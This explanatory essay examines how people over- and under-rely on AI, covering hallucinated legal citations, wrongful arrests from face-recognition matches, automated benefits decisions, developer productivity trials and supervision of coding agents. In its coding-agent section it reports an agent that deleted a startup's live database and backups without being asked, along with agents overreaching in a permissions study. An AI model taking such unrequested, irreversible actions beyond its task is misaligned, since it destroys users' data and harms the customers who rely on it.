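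In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Castel punished the lawyers largely for standing by the cases after others had questioned them, and indicated that he would have viewed the matter differently if they had admitted the problem early.

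Schwartz's prompts made invented cases more likely. He asked for cases that supported the conclusion he wanted, so if there were none, the only correct reply was to say so. Language models seldom gave such replies, partly because developers used tests that rewarded guessing.

The software developer Simon Willison thought at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he calls naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since the spring of 2025. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 cases in 12 countries around the middle of that year. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

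Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, but he also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out fake citations from other sources. His method also misses errors that nobody noticed or that the parties resolved before a judge wrote about them. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to search. A barrister's tracker for the United Kingdom, described by Lee (2026) in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October 2026. It counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so its total is not comparable with Charlotin's.

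In 50 entries from Charlotin's database, all dated between 4 and 17 November 2025, people representing themselves had submitted the material in 29 and lawyers in 19. The other two concerned an expert witness and a judge. In 32 of the 50, the problems included false quotations or sources that did not support the claim. Checking only that each cited case existed would have missed these errors.

The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 a little over halfway through the fourth, although recent decisions may take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. Lawyers do not seem to be using AI less. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But judges may also have stopped remarking on a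 familiar problem, and a misdescribed case is harder to spot than a non-existent one. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he does not think there are that many cases.

### Why lawyers did not look the cases up

Schwartz told the court that he had mistaken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine and had not thought it could make up cases. A search engine may return irrelevant cases, but they will exist, so a lawyer who believed he was using one would read the results for relevance and see no reason to check that they were real.

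That explanation is less convincing after three years of headlines, yet experienced lawyers still file invented cases. In June 2026 South Korea's Intellectual Property Court found that all eight precedents in one filing were fictitious, and the lawyer had 27 years of experience, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this*. A Korean judge told the newspaper that courts used to be able to trust what a brief said. For most of a long career, a properly formatted citation was good evidence that the case existed, because hardly anyone had a reason to invent one, but language models can produce such citations for cases that don't exist.

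Some lawyers believed they had already checked their cases. A Kentucky lawyer told a court in 2025 that he had researched the relevant cases himself, then given ChatGPT the list and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The court found three invented cases and two misdescribed ones in his filing. He probably thought that finding the cases was the risky part and that he had already done it.

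Others checked for errors with the same tool that had made them, as Schwartz did. In Indiana, a man representing himself got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more invented material. Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt, reported in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group had filed a brief with fake cases, then filed a corrected version that contained more fake cases.

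Specialist legal research tools can also hallucinate. Several of them retrieve real documents and then have a language model write an answer from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites research published in 2025 in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures describe earlier versions, but a lawyer who knows that the tool searches a real database could easily trust it more than those results justified.

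The penalties may also be too small to change habits. Only four of the 50 decisions from November 2025 list a monetary penalty, although one came to $28,000, including $25,000 in costs. To a lawyer who expects a warning at worst, even a ten-minute check may not seem worth the time, though his client could lose the case. Small penalties cannot be the whole explanation, because public embarrassment harms a lawyer and checking a handful of citations takes little time. The lawyers' own accounts are also imperfect evidence, because a judge had already caught them and an honest misunderstanding sounded better than laziness.

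### When the error is in the court's own order

Judges can make the same mistake, with worse consequences because court orders are binding. In 2025 a federal court in Mississippi issued an order that named people who were not parties to the case and quoted law that did not exist. The corrected version still cited a non-existent decision, according to 610 KONA's *AI In the Courtroom Leads to Epic Disasters, Thousands of Cases ‘Rejected’*. Judge Henry Wingate later told the US Senate that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft had gone out before the court's usual review. That review might have caught the errors.

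In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations from earlier cases. Charlotin lists the use of AI in the order as implied, so it is an inference.

Judges can also miss invented cases in documents that lawyers give them. In Georgia, a trial judge ruled against the wife in a divorce dispute, signing an order that relied partly on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, which is common practice in American courts, and neither the lawyer nor the judge had looked up the cases. An appeals court cancelled the order in 2025 and said it suspected that AI had produced the citations.

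### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

When police use face recognition to identify a suspect, software compares an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Each comes with a similarity score, which measures how alike the two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

A facial recognition match is weak evidence by itself because the software searches so many faces. If a database holds 250,000 photographs and each innocent person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of resembling the suspect closely enough to match, a search will return 2.5 innocent people on average. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 3.5 matches. If he is not in the database, every match is wrong.

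Police policies commonly treat a face recognition match as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence before making an arrest. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a match alone does not establish probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar rule, but one of its detectives still obtained a warrant for the wrong man.

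Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* uses court documents to trace the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence with a fake driving licence. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the bank's cameras through face-recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile under a different name. Images in the case file show that Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

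Kilmer swore in his complaint that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Police in Florida arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody before getting bail. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arresting someone solely on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also found good reason to think Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and at this stage the judge has to assume that Osorio's account is true.

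If that account is right, the people who might have stopped the case had little to check. A judge who approves a warrant sees the detective's statement, not the search behind it, so a vague phrase like "investigative tools" hides the weakness of the evidence. Defence lawyers made the same complaint in an Ohio case. Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues argue in *State v. Tolbert* that a detective presented a match as a positive identification and left out the software company's statement that its results are only leads. The trial judge excluded the resulting evidence, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

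In the spring of 2025 a woman used stolen identities to defraud banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo, North Dakota. Police in both cities had the same match to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, but responded differently. According to Lipps's lawsuit, the West Fargo police decided not to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Fargo's police obtained a warrant, and US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

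Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that no witness had identified her and no record placed her in the state. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays reporting by Fox News, adds that the detective allegedly never checked her bank or travel records and disregarded her neck tattoo, which the woman in the footage did not have. These are allegations, but in March 2026 the city acknowledged errors in the investigation. If the lawsuit describes West Fargo correctly, officers could tell from the information they already had that the match was too weak.

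Police sometimes look for evidence to corroborate a facial recognition match, but the match biases that evidence. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes how Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail in Missouri. After an assault on a security guard in 2020, police used the software to search more than 250,000 police photographs for a man whose hood and medical mask covered much of his face. The image was blurred, and the software's manual warned that it needed good images. Gatlin was among the results, and nothing else connected him to the crime.

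Officers then showed the victim six photographs, including Gatlin's. The victim had a brain injury and had told them repeatedly that he could not remember his attackers. He first leaned towards another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing. A judge later excluded this identification, and the case ended in March 2024.

Even a properly run line-up is weak confirmation of a face-recognition match. The software picks the people in the database who look most like the suspect, so an honest witness may choose an innocent person because of the same resemblance. In 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 to settle with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. The city also agreed to ban arrests based only on a match or on a line-up that directly followed from one.

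| Case | Check that could have exposed the error |
|---|---|
| Osorio, Kentucky | Finding out where he was on the day |
| Lipps, North Dakota | Checking her travel and bank records |
| Gatlin, Missouri | Finding evidence independent of the photograph |
| Killinger, Nevada | Accepting his valid driving licence |

A Reno casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed a police officer a valid licence in his own name, but the officer suggested that someone at the licensing agency might have helped him get it, and arrested him. A detective later watched a recording of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that her superiors ordered her not to write up her conclusion.

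This looks more like automation bias than the other arrests do, because the officer gave an unverified match more weight than an official document. The casino's security director put the system's false alarm rate at around 10%, while a former guard said about half the alerts were false. Staff joked about the false alerts, but an officer who came only when the casino called him would not have seen them. The casino has settled with Killinger, but his case against the city continues.

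In other cases it is harder to tell whether officers trusted the software too much or did too little work. A detective who believed a match was conclusive would have had no reason to describe it vaguely, though he might have done so out of habit. Either way, an innocent person went to jail because nobody confirmed the match.

### Benefits decisions with and without a reviewer

In the police cases, a person decided to act on the software's output. Michigan's unemployment agency largely automated that decision in October 2013, when it introduced MiDAS, a computer system that compared claimants' statements with their employers' reports. When the two seemed to conflict, MiDAS could send a questionnaire, find the claimant guilty of fraud and demand repayment without an official reading the file.

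Some of the conflicts came from how the system calculated weekly earnings. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight. The system would record her as earning $500 every week, including the eight for which she had reported no earnings.

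The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people no longer used, and MiDAS could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS continued to make fully automatic fraud findings until 2015.

After a federal lawsuit, the agency reviewed its decisions and reported in 2017 that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automatic fraud findings had been wrong. It also reviewed more than 22,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and about 44% of those were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

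No case worker saw the fully automatic findings, so the over-reliance there was by the managers who gave the system a task it could not do. The second group, in which staff played "some part", is closer to automation bias. Its error rate was lower, but that does not show that staff halved the number of mistakes, because they may have handled different kinds of cases and "some part" could mean very little. The error rate was still very high with human involvement.

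The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for closer inspection. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who inspected high-scoring claims were not told why the model had selected each claim. An official in that position can look for something wrong with the claim but cannot tell whether the score itself is based on a mistake.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that families had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but it was only part of what ruined these families. Officials and courts applied the law so strictly that parents who could not document a small part of their costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The inquiry blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

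### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

Officials do not always defer to a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. It combines these estimates into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal is 18 or more, the tool labels an investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

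A fault in the tool then created a natural experiment, because some queries wrongly returned zeros and the score on the screen sometimes differed from the correct one. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done up to the end of 2017. Most of the scoring errors were small.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices began to follow the model's scores more closely. Among cases where the correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

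Workers followed the tool less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory on the screen, but 57% of those that should not have had the label. The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have been labelled mandatory about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

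The investigations suggest that these decisions were sound. In the same range of displayed scores, social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and to 15% of the others. This measure covers only families whom the hotline workers chose for investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several features of the job that probably helped. Workers heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool did not explain its scores, which may have made the fault harder to find but may also have given workers a reason to read the records themselves. Newer workers who have always had a score may not do as well, but the study could not test that.

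It also doesn't show that workers noticed the errors. A worker might have opened an investigation because a caller described an alarming situation, without giving the score much thought. Workers were also much worse at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated these cases about as often as correctly scored ones. Within it, they still investigated 57% of the families wrongly labelled mandatory, though many of those families probably had correct scores just below the threshold, so some of the investigations would have been reasonable.

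### What the cases share

Heavy workloads may well have contributed to skipped checks in busy courts and police departments, but none of these cases includes a measurement of workload. Many of the missing checks would also have taken much less work than what followed. Fargo's police, for example, had Lipps brought some 1,200 miles from Tennessee without, by her account, first finding out where she had been.

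The errors mainly harmed people other than the staff using the systems. Osorio went to jail, and Michigan's claimants had money taken from their wages. Under the checking model described earlier, someone who bears little of the loss from an error has little reason to check. This fits the Allegheny results, where workers were better at catching scores that were too low. A hotline worker who dismisses a report about a child in danger may be held responsible, whereas the family bears the burden of a needless investigation. The fault may also have made the low scores easier to recognise, since the missing history was in the records.

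Contrary evidence existed in nearly every case, but some people came across it more easily than others. Schwartz would have had to leave ChatGPT and search a legal database. The Allegheny workers saw it in their ordinary work, because they had to listen to the call and could read the records whatever the score was. Having the evidence was not enough in Reno, where the officer explained away a genuine licence.

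Collections of cases cannot show how often any of this happens. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches in the United States, but nobody has a count of all the arrests that began with a match. The known cases also tend to be those in which the accused could prove the mistake. Osorio had been at work in another state. An innocent man who had spent that day alone at home might have been convicted or pleaded guilty, and his arrest would not appear in the count.

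## Software, office work and everyday advice

Software developers get quicker feedback on AI than detectives or benefits officials do, because faulty code often fails as soon as it runs. This should give them a good idea of how much AI helps them.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In a randomized trial in the first half of 2025, experienced developers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers do 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers first described each task and forecast how long it would take. The tasks were then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

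Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected time savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

This is evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, not that they accept its errors. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Their mistake was deciding that AI was worth using. Screen recordings show that they used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed, although they were free to work without it.

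The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one, since their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with how long tasks took. But a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found no longer holds, and it never applied to all programmers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers spent on a set task by about 21%, although with a wide margin of error. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study already knew their projects very well, so the AI had less to add.

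METR, which ran the 2025 trial, began a larger one that August with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) calls these results unreliable because more developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours on his own. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Since the missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, the true gain is probably larger than the table shows. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's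 late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate.

The original trial had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

The new figures don't show whether developers now judge the benefit of AI more accurately. Someone who refuses to work without AI in 2026 may be right about its value or may be misjudging it as the developers in 2025 did, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

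### Supervising coding agents

Many developers now use *coding agents*, AI systems that edit files, run commands and use other software to complete a task. An agent may ask for permission before an action, or the user can let it proceed without asking. Developers have to check what an agent does as well as the code it writes, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program.

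Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise the company's agent, Claude Code, which by default asks before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

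Experienced users approve more actions automatically, which looks like complacency, but they also intervene more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder was less impressed, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

More interruptions don't by themselves show better supervision. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, but once they turn off those requests, they can only interrupt. Interruptions would then rise even if people paid no more attention. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. Users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users had enough help to continue alone.

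The interruption rate alone doesn't show the share of errors that users catch, which is the more important measure. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns, and an experienced user's agent, which gets harder work, goes wrong in 20. The new user interrupts 5 times and the experienced user 9 times, and every interruption stops an error. The experienced user then interrupts nearly twice as often but catches 45% of the errors, compared with 50% for the new user.

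The two groups may differ in more than experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, and people who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it well before reaching 750 sessions.

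Two further results from Anthropic fit its interpretation. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. One would expect fewer interventions if the agent had improved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that people who knew more about a task handed over more of it at a time. A typical instruction from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge reached verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

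However, knowing a subject is different from having long experience with an agent, so the second result shows only that people who delegate a lot can do well. The ratings are also partly circular, because Claude itself judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and one sign of expertise was the user correcting the agent rather than the reverse.

Independent evidence is less favourable. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed code and how often they approved seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without looking closely.

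| Group | Often approve at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Review most or all code carefully | 61% |
| Other developers | 67% |
| Know of a security or privacy problem involving agents | 70% |
| Know of none | 43% |

The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, so people's care with code did little to predict their care with actions. The gap between the last two is surprising, since people who have heard of problems ought to be more cautious. It remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so the difference does not seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more incidents and also approve more.

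Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. These developers did not appear to look harder at risky requests or use more safeguards, so the results don't suggest that experienced users were moving their attention to where it is most needed.

Most of the developers still watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, usually because it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason, but that may be because such commands are rarer. Both readings could therefore be partly right, since developers may keep steering the work while paying less attention to requests for permission.

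Wu and colleagues' sample was not representative, and the developers were describing their own habits. A quick approval is also not necessarily careless, since reading one file in a test folder needs little thought and 53% of respondents had restricted what their agents could access. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that scrutiny varied with the action's risk, but also with time pressure and trust in the agent. They warn tool designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may only reflect fatigue.

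*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 actions by an AI agent, seven of which went beyond what it should have done. People who had to approve every action let through 96 of the 238 overreaching ones they saw, or 40%. They had not had months of trouble-free use, so such errors can occur without long experience of a reliable agent.

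Users also can't judge some requests from what appears on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), whose title uses slang for automatic approval of everything, examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. The reports were all of failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval does harm.

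Outsiders could test the two readings directly with public records of agent sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from developers who published their logs. *SWE-chat* (2026), one of its two sources, separates cases where users correct an agent, reject its work or report a failure. Researchers would still have to identify the errors that users missed, then compare the share caught by new and experienced users. Developers who publish their logs may also be more careful than most.

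### An agent that deleted a company's data

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It treated the volume as part of the test environment, but the volume held the company's real data.

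The deletion took nine seconds. The cloud provider, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. It stored the newer backups on the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms could not find records for customers who came to collect their cars. PocketOS had a usable backup from three months earlier and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

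Much of the press coverage concerned the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent's credentials are better evidence, because they had broad permissions and worked on the live system as well as the test one. Jer Crane, the company's founder, blamed Railway's design more than the agent.

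Whether Crane over-trusted the agent depends on what he knew. If he knew that its credentials could delete live data, he was relying on it not to do so. If he thought they worked only in the test environment, he was wrong about the permissions and not necessarily about the AI. In either case, being ready to interrupt would not have helped, since hardly anyone could notice, understand and stop a command within nine seconds. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions it sampled, or one in 125, were irreversible, and an agent can take dozens of actions in a session.

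### Confidence and critical thinking in office work

By late 2025, 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Margondai and colleagues cite. Much of this work is harder to test than code, because a false claim in a report gives no visible sign of error, such as the crash a bug can cause in a program.

Earlier that year, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI and collected 936 real examples. Participants reported less critical thinking about a task when they were more confident that the AI could do it.

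This fits the idea that confidence in AI makes people check less, but the survey can't establish that. An easy task could produce the same pattern, because people are more confident that AI can do it and also have less to think about. The survey relied on people's own accounts of how hard they had thought, and someone who skimmed an answer may not remember doing so. It also did not test whether the AI's output was right. Thinking less about a correct meeting summary may be a sensible way to save time.

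False material in a consulting report for the Australian government got past several professional readers. The country's employment department hired Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting firms, for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025.

Christopher Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed references to works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a legal scholar at his university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

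Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong but did not say that AI had produced them, though the disclosure and the type of error make this likely. Rudge found the problem because he knew the field well enough to doubt that the book existed. An official without that knowledge would have had to look up every reference. The department said the corrections did not change the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but it is then unclear how far the findings depended on the cited sources.

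### News answers and checking habits

In everyday use, often only the user reads the AI's answer. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union organised a test of how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The journalists judged that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. These could include factually correct answers, because the journalists also marked answers down for missing, wrong or misleading sources, for presenting opinion as fact and for leaving out necessary context. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems.

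An earlier BBC test had found significant problems in more than half of answers. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* that about a fifth of the answers introduced factual mistakes, and that the assistants had altered or made up around one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. The lower figure in the later study does not prove that the assistants had improved, because the questions, languages and judges were different. Broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences, which gives them a reason to be strict. Both tests used answers from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to the error rates of current systems.

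The harm from such answers depends partly on how often people check them. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. That figure counts anyone who had done so, so it may include people who usually check.

People may also overstate how often they check an AI's sources. In a six-country survey that the Reuters Institute published in 2025, about a third of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside it in only about 1% of visits. The two studies cover different countries and measure different things, so the gap between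 them suggests that people exaggerate but doesn't show by how much.

People may rarely click a summary's links for reasons other than too much trust. Someone who wants to know when a film came out may have no reason to read further, and someone who doubts the summary can scroll past it to an ordinary result. But the participants also clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits) than when none did (15%), so they were not generally using those results in place of the summary's links.

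Some people check an answer by asking the chatbot again, which works badly if the conversation has influenced the answer. Financial Express describes a 2026 experiment at the University of Arizona in which researchers repeated 100 false statements to chatbots up to 50 times. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first but accepted 18 by the end. Later models did much better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed about 0.08% of the false statements. When the researchers showed four of the models their own mistaken replies in a new conversation, the models corrected every mistake. Checking an answer in a new conversation therefore seems better than asking again in the same one, although it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

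A 2026 rescue on Mount Shasta in California shows how much can depend on checking a chatbot's advice. Three hikers had used Google's Gemini to plan an ascent they expected to take eight hours. The county sheriff said the chatbot had advised them to take far less food and water than they needed. They reached the summit at 7 pm, tried to come down in the dark and spent the night in a canyon before rescuers reached them.

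How much Gemini contributed is uncertain. That depends on what the hikers told it about their route and fitness, and on whether they followed its advice. They also continued to the summit that evening, and a better packing list would not have given them more daylight for the descent.

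## Whether people trust AI too much or too little overall

Most of the failures described so far involve someone accepting a wrong answer. The opposite mistake seldom reaches a court or a newspaper, because a doctor who ignores a correct warning from software looks like any other doctor who missed a diagnosis. In a 2026 survey that Qi and Wang cite, 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done tasks by hand in the previous month, but the survey can't show how many of them would have done better with the tools.

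### When checking a good system makes results worse

The strongest argument that people trust AI too little concerns systems that outperform their users. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the net benefit of a user's review as the number of wrong answers she corrects minus the number of right answers she rejects. If the system is right 90% of the time, her review improves the results only if she is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. A user who corrects 40% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones is fairly good at telling them apart, but in 1,000 cases she corrects 40 errors and introduces 45.

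*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews. People working alone classified 55% of the reviews correctly, and the AI classified 73% correctly. People who saw the AI's answers and made the final decisions reached 69%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, with 370 results. To put different tasks on one scale, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

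| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In a bird-identification task with the same design as the hotel task, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and together they scored 90%.

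An update limited to generative AI found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

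Comparing a team with the better of its two members is also a strict test. A manager often doesn't know in advance which member is better, and when the two are nearly equal, picking the higher measured score favours whichever was luckier.

A negative result doesn't prove that under-reliance was the more common mistake, as the hotel figures show. In every 100 reviews, the AI made 27 errors and people with the AI made 31. People did worse because they rejected four more right verdicts than wrong ones, but many combinations fit that difference. If they corrected 5 of the AI's errors, they accepted 22 wrong verdicts and rejected 9 right ones, so over-reliance was more common. If they corrected 15, they accepted 12 wrong verdicts and rejected 19 right ones, so under-reliance was more common.

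In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues studied how professional radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgement. Seeing the predictions did not consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated its predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, even though the two overlapped.

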